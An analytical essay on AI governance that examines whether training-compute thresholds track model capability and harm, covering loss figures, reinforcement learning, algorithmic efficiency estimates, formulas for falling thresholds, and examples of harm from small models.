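Comparing models within a company is safer than comparing them across the two companies. Each company used its own test data and units, so their losses are not comparable. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

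GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a regulator who ranked the two by loss would have put them in the wrong order. Anthropic's unreleased model from August also has lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower, though a gap that small may mean little.

The table still shows a link between loss and capability. GPT-4.5 had lower loss than GPT-4o and beat it, and their later training was roughly alike, since neither received the special training in reasoning that o1 and o3 did. The models with by far the lowest losses also have by far the highest scores. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's summary that loss usually sets "a lower bound" on what a model can do "but not an upper bound". A model with low loss is therefore unlikely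 to be weak, but one with mediocre loss may still be very good.

The measurements are also in some doubt. OpenAI measured loss on a fairly small sample of its own code, not on text in general. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the older figures may not allow for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of the whole curve could be an artefact. None of these problems would explain the gap between GPT-4o and o3, which appeared within a year of each other and differ mainly in what happened after pre-training.

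### What reinforcement learning adds

GPT-4o and o1 have the same pre-training loss because companies measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage in which the two models differ.

Developers teach a model to reason by giving it problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding tasks. The training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. A model trained on thousands of worked proofs may already have what it needs to write one but still tend to guess, because most text on the internet leaves out the working. In the usual view, as Raschka describes it, pre-training supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model use it.

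Capability can still track training compute when it stops tracking loss, because reinforcement learning also uses compute and a law can count it. Under the EU's general rule for its 10^25 threshold, o3's total should include the reinforcement learning that GPT-4o did not have. Heim and Koessler's 2024 proposal counted only pre-training, so a regulator using it might have seen no difference between the two models.

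But an operation spent on reinforcement learning does not have the same effect as one spent on pre-training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information to learn from than an hour of pre-training. A model gets a correction for every token in pre-training, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then receive feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Reinforcement learning still took OpenAI's models from 127 to 149, so the little information it provided was evidently valuable.

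Two developers could each report 10^26 FLOP, though one used nearly all of it for pre-training and the other used half of it for reinforcement learning. The totals would not show which model was more capable. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe only pre-training, so they provide no way to add the two kinds of compute together.

This also undermines one of the safety standards the white paper suggested. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next. They suggested measuring a jump as a multiple of the compute used for the largest model already known to be safe, with an allowance for better algorithms. The step from GPT-4o to o3 was a large jump in capability, but a regulator who measured it in pre-training compute would probably have seen hardly any jump.

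Kaplan warned that a limit on pre-training loss might push companies towards smaller pre-trained models with more reinforcement learning, which Faisal describes as potentially less safe. A compute threshold that did not count reinforcement learning would create the same incentive, at least if the duties above the threshold were a serious burden.

### What longer answers add

A reasoning model also does better if it reasons for longer before answering. Each token it generates takes roughly two operations per parameter. If a model with 100 billion parameters answers a question in 500 tokens, it uses about 10^14 FLOP. If it generates 50,000 tokens of reasoning first, it uses about 10^16 FLOP. That is a hundred times as much, but only a billionth of the compute used in a training run at the European threshold.

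OpenAI's charts for o1 showed that with about a hundred times more inference compute, the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from roughly 20 per cent to roughly 80 per cent. Scores also rose with the amount of reinforcement learning, but each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helped only about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute.

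No training threshold can capture capability gained from extra computation after training, which the user may pay for. Loss does not capture it either. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI has stated that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps, does not reduce the model's perplexity. Writing a long argument before each word is a good way to solve a hard problem, but it does not seem to help a model predict the next word of someone else's code.

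Researchers had measured effects like these before o1 existed. In December 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues published *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, a review of what developers and users can do to a model after its main training. They looked at five kinds of improvement:

- teaching a model to use tools such as a web browser
- better prompts
- scaffolding, meaning software that runs the model repeatedly and manages its work
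- generating many answers and picking the best
- fine-tuning on better data, often data that a model has produced

These improvements help with different tasks, so the researchers converted them to a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a prompt raises a model's score on a test from 40 to 55, and a larger model in the same family needs eight times the training compute to reach 55 without the prompt, the prompt has a compute-equivalent gain of eight on that test.

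Most of the techniques reviewed had a gain of more than five, and some more than twenty. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. On a task where the gain was twenty, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold, would perform like an unimproved model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the level of the American thresholds.

The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running their own experiments, and a technique that helps as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute on one benchmark may not help at all on another. They also measured gains on the models of 2023, many of which had received little of the training that companies now give every model. But the review was available within two months of Biden's executive order, so the people setting thresholds could already have known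 that training compute was an uncertain guide to what a model would do in use, by a factor of five or more.

### How much of the correlation is left

The link between compute and capability looked strongest when developers were changing little else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of pre-training scaling, when much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from increasing pre-training compute by a factor of a million. Those models rank in the same order by compute as by capability. The early proponents of compute thresholds wrote their papers at the end of this period, and it was natural for them to expect the pattern to continue.

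By thezvi's reading of OpenAI's figures, pre-training changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, and nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and attributed this to reasoning models.

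*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) noted that governments in America, Europe and China were about to enact or revise laws that largely assumed more advanced AI would come from bigger pre-training runs. But evidence was growing that this approach "may be hitting a wall", and companies were starting to turn to having models reason at the time of use.

Caputo was right about the turn to reasoning, but the wall did not last. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Capability had risen quickly for two years or more while loss barely moved, and according to 机器之心's account of the same analysis, it did not speed up to match when loss began to fall faster. A regulator who had worked out in 2023 how much capability a given drop in loss implied would have needed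 a new estimate by 2025 and another by the end of 2026.

The link between training compute and capability has at least one clear exception. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had found that it could improve capability more with extra post-training on a smaller model than with another very large pre-training run.

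How well compute works as a proxy for capability depends on how far apart the models are. The correlation is strong across five or six orders of magnitude, and nothing published in 2026 undermines it. Nobody should expect a model trained with 10^20 FLOP to rival one trained with 10^26. If two models from about the same time differ in training compute by a factor of a hundred, the one trained with more compute is still very likely to be better. Within a factor of ten or twenty, post-training quality and thinking time can easily matter more than training compute. The European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The choice between them greatly affects how many companies the law covers, but the correlation is too weak at that scale to show that a model at 10^26 is in a different class from one at 10^25.

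The third step in the argument, that more capability makes a dangerous capability more likely, has some support from the same period. Lorica notes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in cybersecurity as well as in reasoning and mathematics, and the white paper lists skill at finding software vulnerabilities as a dangerous capability. Anderljung and colleagues expected dangerous capabilities to emerge along with the others, without anyone training frontier models specifically to be dangerous.

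If Kaplan's remark about a lower bound holds for compute roughly as it does for loss, a law that puts duties on every model above a high threshold will seldom apply to a weak one, since a company that spends that much on training normally gets a capable model. The white paper's blanket exemption for models below the threshold is harder to defend. It makes sense only if compute also sets an upper bound on capability, and o3 scored 12 points higher than a model with a much larger pre-training run.

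## The same compute buys more capability each year

A compute threshold is a fixed number, but developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of compute. Suppose training a dangerous model took 10^26 FLOP in 2023, and better methods halved that requirement every year. By 2026 a developer could build an equally dangerous model with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, and a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not cover it.

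The early proponents knew that the same compute would produce more capable models each year, though they did not know how fast a threshold would have to move as a result. Anderljung and colleagues listed this trend as a drawback of their own example figure, and Altman told the Senate that the threshold could move as algorithms improved.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers usually express its growth as a yearly factor. If efficiency triples each year, achieving the same result takes a third of the compute it took a year earlier. Researchers use "algorithmic" loosely to cover better model designs, better training methods and often better data.

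### What people knew in 2023

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much training compute later programs needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier that won a well-known competition in 2012. By 2019, the most efficient program needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, which means it fell by a factor of 1.7 each year.

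Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) repeated the exercise in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* with a statistical model of many image classifiers, and found a faster rate. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* gives the rate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2.5, with an 80 per cent interval of about 1.8 to 6. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they attributed roughly 45 per cent of the progress in image classification to more compute, another 45 per cent to better algorithms, which a count of operations leaves out, and the rest to more data.

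Both studies were about image recognition. The best-known example from language models is LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023. Meta reported that the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 was more than ten times larger. Training that version on a trillion tokens took about 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula, a quarter of GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have covered GPT-3 but not the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA.

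A fourfold saving in training compute in under three years is slower than Erdil and Besiroglu's rate. But the comparison understates the progress, because LLaMA-13B was better than GPT-3. Meta also trained a small model on a lot of text to reduce the compute needed to run it, though a larger model trained on less text could have reached the same performance with less training compute.

### Licences and the spread of capability

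In *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (June 2023), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments could not enforce licensing for long, because training a model to a given level of capability was getting much cheaper. Supporters hoped licensing would keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them. Narayanan and Kapoor thought governments should focus instead on defending the likely targets of an attack.

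If their argument is right, a licensing authority has two bad options. If it leaves the threshold unchanged, developers will eventually build the models it worried about without needing a licence. If it keeps lowering the threshold, it will have to license start-ups and university groups and look for clusters too small to stand out.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that the cost of training a model of a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, which would bring a $100 million training run down to $100,000. Some of this comes from cheaper chips and some from better algorithms. A compute threshold still works reasonably well as chips get cheaper, because the law applies to the additional developers who can now cross it. Better algorithms are the main problem, because they let a developer reach the same capability without crossing the threshold.

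Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown replied in November 2023 in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They agreed that greater efficiency lets more developers reach any given level of performance, which they called the access effect. But it also lets every developer, including the largest, get more from the compute it already has, which they called the performance effect.

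For example, suppose one company trains its best model with 10^26 FLOP and another with 10^24. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then after two years the small company can train a model with the same compute that would originally have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the large company can train one that would have taken 9 × 10^26. The gap is still a hundredfold. At that rate, the small company would need a little over four years to reach the large company's starting point.

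Pilz and his co-authors concluded that the companies that spent the most on compute would tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, so it would be particularly important for them to test their models and share what they learned. Governments could use the time before others caught up to prepare defences, or to slow the spread of the most dangerous capabilities.

This is a good answer if the threshold triggers a reporting or testing duty, because the state gets an early warning that is still useful if the capability spreads later. The answer is poor for a licence meant to keep a capability out of the wrong hands. Someone who wants help with a pathogen only needs a model that is good enough, even if a large company has a better one. Pilz and his co-authors did not dispute this. They wrote that governments would have to prepare for dangerous capabilities becoming widely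 available, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended.

The reply also concerns which developers lead, whereas a legal threshold is a specific amount of compute. If the biggest spenders stayed ahead with training runs of 5 × 10^25 FLOP each, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover none of those runs.

### Why the measured rates disagree

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured the rate for language models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sets of test text and fitted a scaling law in which the same compute becomes more effective over time. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so it fell by a factor of a little under three each year. Their 95 per cent interval was five to fourteen months, which corresponds to a yearly factor of 1.8 to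 5.3.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month figure with two other estimates that seem to agree with it. One is a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the other is a published estimate of about threefold a year. The published estimate is weaker support than it seems, because it is based on the falling price of using open models rather than on the compute needed to train them.

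Ho and several co-authors revisited the question in December 2025 using the capability scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and estimated a rate of about sixfold a year. The older study used loss before post-training, so it missed any later gains, which benchmark scores for finished models include.

The method first estimates how much a model's score rises with compute when the design stays the same. It then treats any further rise as algorithmic progress and calculates how much extra compute would have raised the score by the same amount. Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points, and models with a given amount of compute score 8 points higher than they did a year ago. The year's progress is then equivalent to using about six times the compute (10^0.8). If ten times the compute added only 5 points, the same 8 points would be equivalent to using about forty times the compute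 (10^1.6).

Much therefore depends on the conversion rate, which the researchers estimated from only twelve models, all from three generations of Meta's Llama. They acknowledged that this step caused much of their uncertainty. They also excluded models known to be distilled from larger ones.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published the same month, gives a much higher estimate. It measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. For each of thirteen levels on a benchmark index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any model before them. Across the levels, the median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

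The full version of the post compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was released about seven and a half months later. The newer model did better with about a tenth of the training compute, which amounts to a roughly fortyfold reduction a year. But it writes out long reasoning before it answers, and uses so many more tokens that it costs more to run than the older model. Part of the compute saved in training is therefore used at inference instead.

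The results for individual capability levels varied widely; one was about twofold a year and another about 30,000-fold. The higher figure starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released a model at the same level that seems to have needed far less, and a tenfold improvement in algorithms within that week is implausible.

Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued that Grok 3 and one large Llama model caused the high rates. He withdrew the claim after the post's author repeated the analysis without them and the median stayed at 16, while the average fell to 44. He still thought the method overestimated progress, because developers increasingly train for the tests, some test questions leak into training data, and later models use more compute to answer. But he accepted that a threefold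 catch-up rate was too low.

By the end of the exchange, the forecasts from MIRI's author and Shah were fairly close. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had taken an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train in September 2025. MIRI's author predicted that a year later a developer could match it with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and Shah predicted 3 × 10^23. The compute required would therefore fall by a factor of 20 in a year on the first forecast and about 13 on the second, though MIRI's author gave an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200 for his factor.

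The rate of catching up is more relevant to a compute threshold, because the law's problem is a developer below the threshold who matches a model above it. That developer can distil from existing models or train on text those models generated. The paper that excluded distilled models examined a reasonable but different question, which was how much capability compute produces in a single training run.

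### Gains that need scale

These estimates all assume that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed by the same factor for large and small models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it does not hold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP, but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

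Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. The 2024 study had implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold, even after adding improvements they had not tested themselves. Because the gains overlapped, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 8 in combination, rather than the factor of about 22 expected from multiplying their separate gains.

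The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, was the exception. It replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017, and its advantage grew as models improved. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss (prediction error), and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the experiments and published estimates to 2023 levels of compute gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. That total includes a factor of 352 from the transformer and a further factor of 3.7 from the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data.

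That is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. If it is roughly right, much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from developers using the same few ideas with more and more compute. A developer who stays small gains much less. This weakens the fear that anyone with a modest cluster will soon repeat a frontier training run from scratch.

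In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year.

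Whether progress comes from data matters for regulation, because a small laboratory can download a good public dataset but cannot benefit from an improvement that works only at 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the progress may come from data. It describes the existing estimates as incredibly uncertain and says that relaxing some of their assumptions could change them by nearly a factor of ten.

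None of this work on small models covers distillation or post-training. Small developers may therefore catch up slowly if they train a model from scratch but quickly if they can build on someone else's.

### A threshold that falls by formula

Anderljung and colleagues had a remedy for the objection: the law could lower the threshold automatically as algorithms improve. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, the threshold *t* years after July 2023 would be

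threshold = 10^26 / *g*^*t*

July 2023 to December 2026 is three years and five months, so *t* is about 3.42. At a rate of threefold a year, the formula divides the original figure by about 43, and at sixfold by about 456.

| Basis for the rate | Yearly factor | Time for the compute needed to fall tenfold | Threshold in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7 | 4 years 3 months | 1.6 × 10^25 |
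| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 2.5 | 2 years 6 months | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, loss | 3 | 2 years 1 month | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 1 year 3 months | 2.2 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 10 months | 7.7 × 10^21 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 7 months | 8.4 × 10^19 |

The last two rows are not plausible thresholds. At 60-fold a year, a model with less than a three-thousandth of GPT-3's compute would now match the largest models imaginable in mid-2023. The rates come from two years of data on models that often learned from larger ones, and there is no good reason to expect them to hold for a training run that fits on a few chips. The work on scale-dependence gives a reason they would fail there.

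Even the two middle estimates, threefold and sixfold, lead to thresholds that differ more than tenfold. That is as large as the difference between the European and American thresholds today. A legislature that chose the rate in 2023 would have had little evidence beyond the image studies, and a mistake in the rate compounds every year.

A falling threshold would also eventually cover old models that had not become any more capable. If it fell sixfold a year, GPT-3 would come under the law in September 2026, more than six years after OpenAI built it. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each model with the threshold that applied when its developer trained it.

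With that rule added, the formula works as its designers intended. It still covers models about as capable as a 10^26 FLOP model of 2023, and developers can calculate the threshold years ahead. But it also covers far more models. At 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a duty first meant for perhaps the next generation of the very largest models would apply to something like the two hundred models that Epoch AI had already counted above 10^23 FLOP by 2025.

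Developers' growing budgets create pressure in the other direction, because more models cross any fixed threshold each year. Epoch AI's *Model counts* concludes that regulators would need to either handle many covered models or raise the threshold over time. Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update thresholds and supplement them with other measures.

Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on which models the law is meant to cover. If the aim is to cover the most advanced models at any time, as Toner and Fist preferred, the threshold should normally rise as the leading models use more compute. If the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of danger, which was the white paper's aim, the threshold should fall. A fixed threshold gradually fails at both, because it includes models far behind the leaders and misses models more capable than those it was first meant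 to catch.

American lawmakers have kept using the threshold of 10^26 FLOP from Biden's executive order of October 2023. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a model trained with just under that amount in December 2026 will be about as capable as one that would have taken 3 × 10^27 FLOP with the methods of October 2023.

### Frontier models below 10^26

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took considerably less. Kaplan disclosed this on 4 December, in the article that gave Anthropic's loss figures. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, wrote the same day that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models.

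Proponents of thresholds had instead expected training compute to keep growing quickly. Heim and Koessler assumed that it would quadruple each year. At that rate, a company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP for its best model in mid-2023 would have used about 2 × 10^27 by December 2026, more than twenty times the American threshold.

Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability to rapid improvements in algorithms in recent years, 机器之心 reports. A model's total training compute is now a much worse indicator of what it can do than its pre-training loss. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Gundlach and colleagues that progress depends on ever more compute, though their evidence stopped at 2023 and covered only pre-training.

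Anthropic did not name the models below the threshold. In the discussion that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov thought that they probably included several versions of Claude Opus. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 had taken about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that newer methods had since cut the compute needed by a factor of three. If so, Anthropic could now train an equally good model with about 10^26 FLOP. A model that took clearly more compute than the threshold in June could be matched by the end of the year with compute right at the threshold.

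Kaplan expects the gap between compute and capability to widen. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if nothing limits the pace of its research. The usual objection to compute thresholds was that followers could catch up without crossing them. If Kaplan is right, a threshold of 10^26 could miss the leaders as well.

Pilz and his co-authors could still be right that the companies with the most compute will be the first to reach new capabilities. Kaplan regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But counting all the compute a company uses for research would separate the leaders from the rest much better than counting the operations used to train a single model, although it would not show which of their models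 is dangerous.

The disclosure also depends on how compute is counted. If Anthropic left out the compute used to generate private training data, some of its models would have a higher total under the European Commission's rules, which include it. Models somewhat below 10^26 can still be far above the European threshold of 10^25. Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold at that level for large developers.

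McCandlish wrote that the figures had important implications for regulation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan considers training compute no longer a sufficient indicator of capability. Faisal writes that, to pace development, Kaplan would combine a score for the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results.

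These measurements are much closer to what regulators worry about, and better algorithms would not make them outdated in the same way. But like any capability test, they require an existing model, so regulators cannot use them to decide which duties apply before training. Kaplan would keep pre-training loss as an early warning.

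## Small models can do harm and large ones may not

Better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute each year. Early critics of compute thresholds also raised an objection that would hold even if algorithms stopped improving, which was that the size of a training run is a poor guide to how much harm a model will do. Some narrow models are dangerous but cost little to train, and modest systems had already hurt people through discrimination, fraud and fake images. A model can also be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Proponents usually replied that compute was only meant as a first filter, which answers some of these claims much better than others.

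### Cheap models with a narrow purpose

The standard example comes from *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022). Some of them worked at a small American company that used AI to look for new medicines and normally steered its software away from toxic molecules. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, they had the software look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

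Companies can train models of this kind with very little computing power. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about 1/50,000 of the European threshold of 10^25 and 1/500,000 of the American one. Any threshold high enough to exempt university research would also exempt a model trained on one chip for a week.

The experiment is weaker evidence of danger than the number of molecules suggests. Urbina and colleagues did not make any of the molecules, and the toxicity ratings were only predictions. Someone who wanted a weapon would still need the ingredients, equipment and skill to produce it. The researchers were also experts who could interpret the software's output. Anderljung and colleagues were more worried about a general-purpose model that could guide a non-expert through the whole process, which a program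 that only lists molecules cannot do. But the example makes it easy to believe that a dangerous model could fall far below any plausible compute threshold, which is all the critics needed to show.

The white paper had largely conceded the point by leaving narrow models to more targeted laws. President Biden's executive order instead set a second reporting threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the main one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes. The lower threshold would not have covered the drug-discovery software, which worked with chemical molecules. A week's training on one A100 would also have used only about one five-hundredth of the threshold amount.

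The lower threshold did cover some large biology models, but compute is a doubtful guide to danger even among these. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA, with 40 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion tokens. Training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula, far above the order's biology threshold and about a fifth of the European one. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants to make misuse harder. Including those genomes would have required very little extra compute but might have made the model much more dangerous.

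### Harms that came before the large models

Many of the people AI had harmed by 2023 were harmed by small models. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost and used this as a measure of how ill the patient was. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

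Predicting bills from insurance records takes almost no computation compared with training a language model. The harm came from choosing a bad proxy and using it to make decisions about millions of people. A regulator could have found the fault by comparing the software's scores with patients' actual health, but not by measuring its training compute.

Fraud and fake images provide similar cases. Stupp (2019), in *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case*, reported that the head of a British energy company had sent €220,000 to criminals after a phone call from someone he thought was his boss at the German parent company. The company's insurer believed the caller had used software to imitate the boss's voice. The same year, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues counted 14,678 deepfake videos online for *The State of Deepfakes* and found that 96 per cent were pornographic,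 typically showing women who had not consented.

All three cases are older than GPT-3, which used only about a three-hundredth of the compute in the American threshold. Newer image generators are larger, but making fake nude pictures of a classmate still does not require a frontier model. The generator in the European Commission's worked example took about 1.1 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly a ninetieth of the level at which the EU's stricter duties apply.

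These cases show that a law with only a high compute threshold would leave most of the known victims of AI unprotected, but not that the threshold would be bad at finding models that might help someone make a weapon. Proponents of thresholds could accept all of these cases and still want developers to report their largest training runs. The disagreement was partly over priorities, because a legislature that spends a year on frontier models may have little time left for hospital software.

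### The same model in different settings

A program that predicts who will miss an appointment can help a clinic decide whom to remind. A court could use much the same program to decide which defendants stay in jail until their trial. The second use can do far more harm, even if both programs took the same compute to train. The harm also depends on whether a person checks the output, how easily someone can appeal, and how many people the decisions affect.

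A company that puts a general-purpose language model into a toy knows much more about the likely harm than the company that trained the model. This is a good reason to put some duties on the companies that use models. But a stolen model, or one that can find security holes in other people's software, may be dangerous whatever its developer intended it for.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute also reflects use to some extent. They expect more capable models to be used more widely and relied on more heavily, so their failures will have larger consequences. This is probably partly true, but companies also have a reason to serve most users with the cheapest model that is good enough, so a company's largest model may have fewer users than a smaller one. Heim and Koessler suggest adding the number of users as a second criterion to catch the most widely used models.

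### Tiers based on impact

In November 2023, EU negotiators were arguing about whether the AI Act should regulate foundation models at all. France, Germany and Italy wanted binding rules for applications built on foundation models, and only codes of conduct for the models themselves. Other negotiators wanted tiers, with stricter duties for the most important models, which required a criterion for placing a model in the upper tier.

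Rishi Bommasani, of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), took up this question that month in *Drawing Lines*. He accepted the idea of tiers but wanted to base them on a model's impact on society rather than on training compute. Regulators could judge impact by, for example, how many products depend on a model and how many people use those products. If a bank's customer service, a hospital's records and ten thousand smaller products all rely on one model, a single fault can affect all of them, whatever the model cost to train.

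Two weeks later, Stanford CRFM (2023) published a proposal for the Act that differed from the position of France, Germany and Italy. It called placing all the burdens on application developers "myopic". Model providers often have more bargaining power than the companies that build on their models and can use it to shape the contracts between them. The proposal had a generic tier, in which every provider would disclose information at little extra cost, and a high-impact tier above it.

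Others shared parts of the objection that year. In March, Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on language models together, responded to the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They argued that the harms of AI were already real and came from the people and companies deploying automated systems, so regulators should concentrate on those. IBM's Christina Montgomery told the Senate that rules should apply to uses, and Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to defend likely targets instead of licensing models. IBM was selling AI to businesses, while Gebru and her co-authors were among the industry's harshest critics, so their agreement carries some weight.

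Impact is closer than compute to what most people mean by harm. But like a user count, it can't be measured early enough to trigger duties during training, and it misses a lone malicious user. It works much better for harms that grow with the number of people affected, such as biased decisions or a fault that spreads through many products.

The AI Act sets a compute threshold but also lets the Commission use other criteria to designate models below it for the stricter duties. One criterion is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A popular model trained with 10^24 FLOP could therefore get the stricter duties if the Commission designates it.

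By 2025 the two sides disagreed less. Bommasani was a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts prepared at the governor's request. The experts considered compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on development cost, though best used with other measures. They thought thresholds based on observed impact were promising but had practical problems.

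### Compute as a first filter

In 2024, Heim and Koessler gave the fullest reply to the objection. They wanted to use compute only to select models for closer scrutiny, and only for one class of risk, large-scale harm to society from general-purpose models. They accepted that some models trained with a lot of compute pose little risk and some trained with little compute pose significant risk.

They expected laws on other subjects to deal with part of the second problem. A state can forbid discrimination in hiring, prosecute fraud and control dangerous chemicals without knowing how anyone trained a model. They wrote that most requirements in a complete set of AI rules should not depend on training compute.

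Most of this position was already in the 2023 white paper, before the critics had made their case, so it would be unfair to call it a retreat. In that paper, Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models to other laws, treated compute as a starting point and wanted test results to determine how a developer could release a model. Whittlestone and colleagues also wanted a threshold high enough to exempt most work.

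But a reader in 2023 had to piece the reply together from scattered passages. The white paper used one definition of frontier AI for everything from registration to licences, and its appendix suggested exempting every model below a compute figure. Altman suggested to the Senate an intensive licence for systems above a threshold, which is much more than a filter. Heim and Koessler wrote explicitly that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a developer needs. A critic who objected in 2023 to compute deciding everything was attacking a stronger position than the white paper's, though some of the paper's wording suggested that position.

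The reply works well for large models that turn out to be harmless. The developer tests the model, finds nothing alarming and has wasted some time and money. But nobody tests the dangerous models that the filter lets through, so it cannot correct those mistakes.

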